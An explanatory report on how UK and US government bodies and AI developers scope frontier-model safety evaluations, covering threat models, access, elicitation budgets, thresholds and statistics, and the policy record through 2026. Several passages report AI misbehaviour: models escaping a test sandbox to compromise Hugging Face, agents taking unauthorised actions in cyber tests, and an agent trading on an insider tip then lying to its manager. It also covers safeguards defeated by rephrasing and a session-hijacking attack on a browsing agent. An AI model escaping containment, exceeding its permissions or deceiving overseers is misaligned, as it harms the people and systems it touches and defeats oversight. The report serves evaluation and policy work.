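# How governments and AI developers decide what frontier models are tested for

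## What has to be decided before a model is tested

A frontier model is an AI model with capabilities at or near the best of its time. The term nearly always refers to the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that helps a student find a fault in a program can also help a criminal find one in a hospital's network. Governments and developers therefore test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak protections, sometimes before release and sometimes after. They call such a test an evaluation. It consists of a set of tasks that evaluators give to a model and rules for scoring its responses.

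The evaluation scope is the set of decisions made before a test begins: which risks it covers, which version of the model it uses, what access the evaluators have, what result counts as a warning, what the test may interact with, and who receives the findings. Between 2023 and 2026, governments and developers made these decisions through voluntary agreements, executive orders, laws and contracts. Voluntary agreements often take the form of a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how two bodies will work together that courts usually cannot enforce.

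Two of the main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators are private or non-profit bodies that test models or audit developers but are not developers themselves.

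### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when its evaluators try to get its best performance. A safeguard evaluation measures how well a developer's protections stop people from misusing the model. The two can give different results because a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model may refuse to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but write a good one once the user rephrases the request. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes early experiments in which basic prompting broke language models' safeguards immediately and more sophisticated techniques took only a couple of hours.

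UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks the developer to begin by stating a requirement, for instance that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks, and naming the relevant threat actors. The developer then lists its protections. Some stop people with access from getting harmful output, others keep threat actors out of the system, and both need maintenance as new attacks appear. The developer next gathers evidence, such as attacks by hired testers, sets a schedule for reassessment, and writes a judgement on whether all of this meets the requirement. Without the requirement, a finding that testers needed six hours to get through a filter would mean little, because the developer would not have specified how long the filter had to hold.

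Governments have several reasons to want both kinds of test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which draws on the institute's first year of work, lists independent verification of companies' claims first. Repeated tests let officials track changes in capabilities and safeguards and adjust policy to match. Government evaluators can also build national security information into a test. However, UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system "safe" and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions.

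### The decisions in order

The first decision is the threat model, an account of who could cause what harm with a model, and by what steps. A novice who wants to disable a local utility needs different help from a state-backed team that already has the skills and wants speed. UK AISI holds that if the concern is novices, the test prompts should imitate them, perhaps by reusing what such users typed in recorded sessions. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A detailed threat model often requires sensitive information about particular routes to harm, so it makes sense for government agencies to help write it.

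Not everyone agrees that a test needs a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to harm. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, records the views of nine countries and the European Union. It treats the use of threat models as an open question because some evaluations only measure performance on public benchmarks. A government worried about misuse still needs a threat model, because a score alone does not show how harm could occur.

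Evaluators next choose the task. They cannot ask a model to help cause a real outbreak, so they use a proxy. The cheapest is a set of questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives VCT as an example, a virology test with 322 questions about practical laboratory work, written by PhD-level virologists. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an adversary would. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Of these, it comes closest to measuring whether the model adds to the danger, which is what a government wants to know.

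The choice between these methods often depends on how long they take. UK AISI estimated that an automated test, with checking and reporting, takes one or two weeks, while full red-teaming or an uplift study can take several. It planned to run the quick tests everywhere and follow up worrying results with the slow ones, though it said it did not yet know how often a quick test would miss something. The International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automation also biases evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

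Evaluators then need a model to test. If they get it before release, known as pre-deployment access, their findings can still change the product, but they have little time. UK AISI prepared for this by approving its experiments, and even draft reports, before the model arrived. It also considered doing most of the work on earlier "proxy" versions, though this leaves open how similar a proxy has to be. For capability evaluations, it asks for both the version that the public will use and a reduced-safeguard version, from which the developer has removed some or all refusals and filters. It also wants fine-tuning access, which lets it train the model further. OpenAI's framework for its own tests, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise calls for a version that almost never refuses, and for fine-tuning if the company is going to release the model's weights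 (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats information about the model and time to work on it as dimensions separate from access to the model itself.

How hard the evaluators try can change the result as much as the choice of model. Capability elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools, settings or extra training. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular reported on tests that gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, though a reliable estimate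 needs many runs. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later described a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure even for models that could complete the attack with more tokens.

Extra computing does not always raise scores. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget, and UK AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if evaluators tune their prompts on the questions they use for the reported results. The International Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, then 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score.

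A threshold is the result at which a developer or agency has said it will treat a model differently, for instance by adding protections or holding back a release. In the long term, UK AISI aims to define in advance which evaluation results would count as crossing each threshold. The argument over what a score means would then happen before the test, when nobody knows whom the answer will inconvenience. Some thresholds are secret, including the one for cyber capability in a US executive order of 2026.

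Evaluators also need to limit what a model can access during a test. They usually confine an agent that can run code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The International Network advises them to switch off internet access where the task does not require it, partly because a model may look up the answers. A larger reason is that a model may attack outside systems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes reports from July 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a sealed environment resembles a real target less closely, so evaluators have to trade realism against containment.

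The last decision is who will receive the results and in how much detail. Developers need enough detail to fix a weakness, and officials need a finding they can act on. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) warns that hidden assumptions and badly measured uncertainty can make it impossible to base a decision on a benchmark result. In 2024, UK AISI published a selection of results but kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. It has since sought guarantees that developers will not log its tests. The International Network's members agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the main finding, but they have not agreed on how much to publish when describing the method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

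### Who designs the test

No single party has everything these decisions require. The developer knows how the model behaves, which prompts and tools bring out its best performance, and what the company's own tests found. A government agency may have classified knowledge about weapons or adversaries, and it has a public mandate. Outside evaluators have specialist skills, such as virology or breaking into networks. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, sets out four arrangements for dividing one part of the work, the development of evaluations.

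| Who develops the evaluation | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency alone | Information security; independence; access to classified information | Heavy use of public resources; no stimulus to a wider field of evaluators |
| An agency together with contracted experts | Specialised expertise; easier oversight; access to classified information | Heavy use of public resources; coordination costs |
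| Third parties, with funding from agencies or AI companies | Growth of the field; replication; freedom to experiment | Less quality control and oversight; less public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise; low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

The company has a conflict of interest because it gains when its model passes a test. Thurnherr and colleagues see a milder conflict among third-party evaluators, since those that depend on repeat business from developers have a reason to please them. One remedy they suggest is having an agency negotiate model access for the evaluator.

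To choose among the four, they first ask who has the skill, clearances, access and money to build the test. Among those who are able, they look for speed and independence, and ask whether a public body could tell if the evaluation did not work. They assign two examples concerning biological weapons differently. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced weapons may draw on classified information and needs deep access to the model, so they assign it to agencies. They assign a study of whether a model helps people through non-classified information to several funded third parties, and companies might also be required to develop their own tests. They treat tests of cyber misuse the same way when these are done without access to the model's inner workings. Their choice of who should write a test therefore depends more on secrecy and access than on the subject of the risk.

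Several of the paper's criteria rest, by its own account, on questions that research has not answered. Its scheme also covers how to build tests, but not how to get access to a model to run them on. No matter who writes the test, the developer controls access to an unreleased model unless a law or contract requires it to share.

### Two successes in ten attempts

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice of threshold. An agency wants to know whether a model can break into a simulated company network by itself and copy out a file. Its evaluators test a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and it succeeds in two of ten attempts, each with the same token budget. Ten attempts is realistic, since UK AISI averaged ten runs for some recent models on a simulated corporate attack.

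If a model succeeds in some attempts but fewer than half, officials will hear that it has crossed the agency's threshold if that threshold was set at "any success", but not if it was set at "half of attempts".

The reassuring message is also shakier than it sounds, because ten attempts are a small sample of what the model would do over thousands. A 95% confidence interval expresses that doubt as a range, from a method that captures the true success rate about 95 times in 100. The usual textbook formula gives −5% to 45% here, which includes impossible negative rates and appears to exclude a half. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that formula for small tests and sets out several alternatives, among them the Wilson interval. For a success share p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the two calculations are:

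- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

With p = 0.2 and n = 10, the centre is 0.283 and the half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports that the method stays close to its stated accuracy with as few as three runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses it for pass-or-fail results after comparing several methods.

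So the agency cannot quite rule out a true success rate of one half, because a model with that rate would succeed in two or fewer of ten attempts about 5% of the time. A few more attempts could settle the question.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval | "Any success" | "Half of attempts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% | Not crossed | Not crossed; interval excludes a half |
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | Crossed | Not crossed; interval includes a half |
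| 3 of 15 | 7% to 45% | Crossed | Not crossed; interval excludes a half |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | Crossed | Not crossed; interval excludes a half |

If a model crosses a threshold by succeeding even once, the threshold is incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts, because each additional attempt makes a success more likely. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so whoever chooses the number has a large influence on the result. If the threshold is success in half of attempts, more attempts make the result more reliable.

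The right threshold depends on the threat model. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that rare successes matter, because if a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself even occasionally, the cost of trying again may be the only barrier left. The firm proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 a run, roughly UK AISI's average for its largest budget in March 2026, the invented model costs $50 per successful break-in, which would deter almost nobody. The success rate on a single attempt is a better guide when an attacker's first failure sets off an alarm.

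The token budget affects the result before any of this arithmetic begins. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. In a test of ten attempts, the model would have about a 60% chance of never succeeding on the smaller budget, and officials would then hear that it had failed. On the larger budget, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

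## The UK AI Security Institute and voluntary access

UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. It tests models with developers' permission, under arrangements that began with a summit in November 2023.

### The Bletchley pledge

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration. A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies then met without China to discuss testing. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

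The UK government published the resulting chair's statement as *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, and acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after deployment. The governments planned to build their own testing capacity and, where safe, to share results with other countries that would receive the model. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

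The wording did not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and it set no penalty for refusing. Governments accepted a growing role in externally testing models developed in their own countries, which for most of these companies meant the United States. Britain had to rely on a vaguer line that preserved the responsibilities of governments wherever companies deployed their models.

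Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that his team had tested a frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The report came out in May 2024, shortly before a second summit in Seoul, and named neither the model nor the companies. The test results that the institute published that month came from models already public. It is hard to say that any company had broken the pledge, because one still discussing terms could claim to be collaborating.

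Testing then became more frequent. UK AISI reported several pre-deployment tests by the end of its first year. In an October 2025 written answer about testing before and after deployment, ministers said it had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### The list of risks

The institute began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four priorities for the institute's early tests, and the list has changed several times since.

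| Date | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Dual-use capabilities, including cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion and disinformation; societal impacts, including bias; weaknesses in safeguards and security; loss of control |
| February 2024 | Misuse, with a focus on chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks; societal impacts; autonomous systems; safeguards |
| February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attacks; threats to human control; crime, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech excluded |
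| July 2026 | Cyber risks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control and alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) |

The last two rows come from ministers' announcements and evidence, so an omission does not prove that the institute has stopped a line of work.

In February 2024, UK AISI said it had chosen risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had skilled staff or could find a partner that did. Later that year it prioritised the risks with the greatest potential for harm, subjects on which government has special expertise, such as national security, and work that others were not doing. These criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, and they mean the early list partly reflected whom the institute had managed to hire.

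The early list included tests unrelated to national security. In one, researchers asked a language model for career advice for an invented teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the teenager's parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told that they were less affluent.

When Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He kept its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control. *UK AI Security Institute established*, from the trade association ADS, reports that the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

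The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute's societal impacts team had already begun studying criminal misuse in 2024. In a written statement on the renaming (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government repeated a warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. It also promised the institute would test models from any source, "open or closed".

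A minister had nevertheless used a speech to remove a subject from the list. The institute may choose independently of developers which risks to test for, but it is part of a government department and must follow the government's priorities.

### One test from request to publication

UK AISI's *Early lessons*, from the institute's first year, describes a procedure that was still a pilot. The institute cannot test every release, so it first looks for models that are likely to match or exceed the best existing ones. Staff estimate this partly from the computing power used in training, and they also consider how widely available the model will be. The institute then has to ask for access. It gives each main company one code name and each pre-deployment exercise another, and it restricts information to named lists of people who need it.

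AISI staff complete much of the test design before the model arrives. They write down the threat model, the tasks, the scoring rules, the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and the baselines, which are the scores of human experts, novices or other models for comparison. AISI calls this preregistration, a scientific term for committing to a method before seeing the data. Staff leave the final prompts and tool settings open because they can tune those only once they have the model. Preregistration should make it harder for a developer to influence the questions, since AISI has approved its experiments before access begins.

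Besides access to the public and reduced-safeguard versions of the model, UK AISI wants regular conversations with the developer's employees who have the most experience testing it. They can explain which techniques bring out the model's abilities, which safeguards the developer plans to add and what its own tests found. The institute uses the developer's results to calibrate its own.

UK AISI tests models in three tiers. The first consists of automated tests. In the second, staff spend one or two weeks on tailored prompting, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert red-teaming. The third consists of full red-teaming or uplift studies. A model moves up a tier if it appears more capable than earlier systems in an area of concern, or if the results are otherwise worrying. A model that went through all three tiers would need a month or more of testing, which may be longer than a company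 with a release date wants to wait.

The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before a model is released. It might describe an attack that got through the safeguards, or a subject on which the model complied with openly harmful requests. It does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and the developer decides what to do about it. The institute may then publish some of its findings, leaving out proprietary and sensitive information. In its first year, it was still working out how to tell companies about findings that might relate to national security, and how much of its method to reveal so that they would trust the results.

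UK AISI acknowledged several weaknesses in its testing. Choosing models by their computing power could miss a dangerous system that needed less of it. Tight deadlines made it hard to check the quality of the work. Red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once, so their results gave little indication of how often an attack would succeed. The institute also said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined attacker could.

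Because of these problems, the Institute asks developers for enough time to test, check and report before deployment, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off. It also wants to agree with companies on shared thresholds and the protections each threshold should require.

Time was still a problem in 2026. At a Business and Trade Committee session on 8 July, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that a compressed testing window had left the institute with only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He added that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both could be right, since a team can run a wide range of tests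 and still not have time to check the version that the public will use.

### Agreements and contractors

The institute has turned the general pledge into arrangements with individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it early access under voluntary agreements, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Microsoft reached an agreement with the institute in May 2026. Because such agreements are voluntary, a developer can legally withhold a particular model.

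The institute also relies on outsiders for some of its expertise. By February 2024, it had partnered with 22 organisations. The security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and discrete tasks, and its experts judged how well language models did on each. Nobody compared the results with those of novices working without a model, so the study could not measure how much the models would help a novice. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, built a simulated trading firm in which an AI agent received an illegal insider tip. The agent acted on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards.

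The people who divide an attack into tasks, or invent the trading firm in a test scenario, make many of the smaller decisions about what is tested. Officials may choose "cyber misuse" as a subject and leave a contractor to decide what a model must do to count as dangerous.

In July 2025, DSIT awarded Rethink Priorities UK, a small research organisation, a contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the contract's value as £5 million, twice the initial £2.5 million estimate. The department received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises. Quality counted for 70% of the assessment, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The notice does not explain the higher price or list the tests the money would pay for.

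### Independence and dependence

UK AISI may have a different form of the conflict of interest that Thurnherr and colleagues see in commercial evaluators. Taxpayers fund the institute, but it still relies on developers for access to their next models. An institute in that position might avoid awkward questions or soften critical findings.

UK AISI claims that independent evaluators have no conflict of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". The history of its list of risks supports this claim with respect to developers. Government papers set the first priorities, a minister announced the main change, and there is no sign that a company had a subject removed. Preregistration gives the institute some further protection.

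Even if a developer accepts the institute's choice of topic, such as biological weapons, it can still narrow or weaken the test by limiting time or access. If it offers ten days, the institute has no time for an uplift study. If it supplies only the public version of the model, refusals may hide some of the model's abilities.

The institute's publication record is mixed. In 2024, it reported that basic techniques could defeat the safeguards of the public models it had tested. In August 2026, according to The Indian Express, it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed that agents using them had taken unauthorised actions in its cyber tests. The institute would probably have left out the names if it had been afraid to offend its two most important suppliers.

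However, Narayan also told MPs that the institute's work appears in the "safety cards" that accompany models. Developers publish these cards, so the public learns of some findings through the company whose model was tested.

The government has been less open about who provides access. After Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June another minister told the House of Lords the institute had access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Ministers have thus announced access when the institute had it, but declined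 to list the companies that had not given it. This weakens a voluntary system, because a developer that refuses has little public criticism to fear.

Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a request for a meeting.

The institute's dependence on others became much more obvious that month, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic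 did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to US organisations.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He wrote that its relationships allowed it to test "a range of models" that represented jumps in capability across the industry. Narayan had claimed in July that the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

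On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access to frontier systems, he said a country that depends on foreign technology cannot assume any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

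The objection about goodwill is therefore only partly right. Developers control which models the institute gets and for how long, and the US government can influence that access even when a developer is willing to grant it. But there is little evidence that developers choose the institute's questions or suppress its criticism.

### The debate on a legal duty

In July 2025, a parliamentarian asked about mandatory pre-deployment testing, and the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That October, Narayan instead answered a similar question by describing the voluntary system.

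In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the government should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that existing law already covered a number of these cases, according to Westminster Brief. A law requiring xAI to submit Grok for testing would have given the institute access, but someone would still have needed the authority to act on the result.

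Narayan gave his fullest defence in July, in his exchange with Maynard. He argued that the important thing was to be able to examine models before release, which Britain already could. He knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had obtained such access by law. Britain was also the only country apart from the United States with access to unreleased models from all three leading developers. He said it had gained this access through "capability, not statute", because the institute's staff were good enough that companies wanted to work with them. He did not rule out legislation, but said that anyone proposing to replace a working method should show that the alternative would work better.

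Maynard replied that Britain could not stop a dangerous model from being released. Narayan agreed and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, because they were spreading openly beyond the reach of its laws. He said the country therefore also had to make its infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

The events of September weakened the claim that expertise is enough to secure access, but they did not show that a law would have worked better. Parliament could forbid a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and a British law could not override the wishes of the White House. A legal duty would have more effect on a developer that wanted British customers. Lawmakers would also have to decide what the institute tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent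 Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a rule might cover only the base model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

Other parliamentarians want to go further than testing. In September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill that would ban developing artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

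In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

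The committee that had questioned Narayan later became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 18 November, its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

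Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a model's deployment. This division would let the institute remain a technical partner to developers while the regulator compelled them to cooperate. Developers might still become more guarded with the institute if its findings could lead to a ban.

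Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the government's latest position on 30 November, acknowledging that the existing approach might not always be sufficient (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

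## The US agreements between CAISI and five developers

CAISI, the US testing body, depends on developers' consent much as UK AISI does. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The government has not published the agreements, so outsiders know about them only from press releases, officials' remarks and the companies' accounts of the results.

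### The memoranda of August 2024

The Department of Commerce set up CAISI, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum created a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

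The announcement left most of the evaluation scope open. NIST referred to "a range of risk areas" without naming any. It did not explain who would decide which models were major enough to test, how long before release CAISI would get them, or whether evaluators would receive a version with reduced safeguards or only the public one. It gave no threshold at which a finding should delay a release, and it did not mention any right for CAISI to publish results that a company disliked. The memoranda may settle some of these points privately. But a framework for CAISI to receive access is weaker than a requirement that companies provide it, and NIST mentioned no penalty for releasing a model untested.

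NIST has been more open about the agreement it uses for its research consortium, which it has published as a template. The AI Safety Institute Consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. Its members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract federal law has provided for since the 1980s. Under that law, a federal laboratory can offer its partner staff time, facilities and equipment, but no money. The law also sets rules on who may use resulting inventions and allows the government to keep some research results confidential for up to five years.

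The comparison is limited because the two documents serve different purposes. There is little reason for an agreement that a university can sign to specify how many days before release a developer must hand over a model. Still, the comparison shows that NIST can publish the standard terms of a research partnership without exposing any company's secrets. In principle, the agency could also publish its standard terms for model testing, leaving the dates and technical details blank.

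In 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, widened its scope to include AI innovation and adoption, and set up six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

### Scale AI and testing by a private company

In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, announced that its research arm would write new tests with the institute. Scale would run them for any developer that asked. A developer could test its model once and choose whether to share the results with the institute and similar bodies abroad.

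Scale argued that the plan would save governments from building expensive testing facilities that could not keep up with demand. It would also give small developers access to tests that the institute had no time to run for them. The institute would use the resulting data to inform standards and policy.

Scale compared the tests to college readiness exams, and the subjects it mentioned were mathematics, reasoning and coding rather than weapons or cyber-attacks. More importantly, the developer would decide whether the government saw its results. Companies would have more reason to share good scores than alarming ones, so the institute might have received a flattering sample. Scale also had the commercial conflict of interest that Thurnherr and colleagues describe, since it sold services to the companies whose models it would test. That conflict grew in June 2025, when Meta, itself a frontier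 developer, bought 49% of Scale.

### The new name and the narrower scope

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and would lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. These evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

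The department did not define "demonstrable". The word most naturally means that evaluators can show the risk in a test, as they can when a model writes a working exploit. That standard favours risks for which good tests already exist over harms such as loss of human control, where researchers still disagree about what a test should look like. It can also become circular, since a risk may remain undemonstrated only because nobody has paid to demonstrate it.

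The institute's new name dropped the word "safety", and the description of its work shifted from the broad research on "safety risks" promised in the 2024 memoranda to national security. The new examples omitted nuclear and radiological risks, although the institute had been coordinating work on them since the previous November. Because the examples were introduced with "such as", the description did not rule out continuing that work.

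The department also gave CAISI new tasks. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome. This last task fits poorly with the others because it requires a scientific agency to argue a position about the industry whose products it measures.

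Lutnick explained the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to regulate developers, and the part of its work he kept was the voluntary agreements he had criticised along with it. His complaint makes more sense as a statement about political content. A month later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which is in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks for American developers, while telling CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

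The White House had dropped the language of safety, but its plan still gave CAISI some work closer to what the old institute did. The centre was to help the defence research agency DARPA start a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and on ways of controlling AI systems. It was also to contribute to guidelines that other agencies could use for their own evaluations, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

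This may be why people reacted so differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and a sign of support from both parties (Chris MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

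MacKenzie's group was right about the testing, which continued with the same two companies, but Carvao was right that the subjects had changed and that nobody outside the administration had needed to agree. A US cabinet secretary made the change by announcement, much as the British minister Peter Kyle had four months earlier when he removed bias and freedom of speech from UK AISI's remit.

### The security work of 2025

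The clearest evidence of what the memoranda achieved is NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published three months after the renaming. NIST reported that CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, had helped both companies find security problems in their systems and improve how they measured security. NIST gave no details and referred readers to the companies' own posts.

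OpenAI described CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for a user. The testers found two security weaknesses that the company had not known about. A skilled attacker who combined both with a method of misleading the agent could have taken control of what the agent had access to during a session and posed as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed both weaknesses within one business day of receiving the report.

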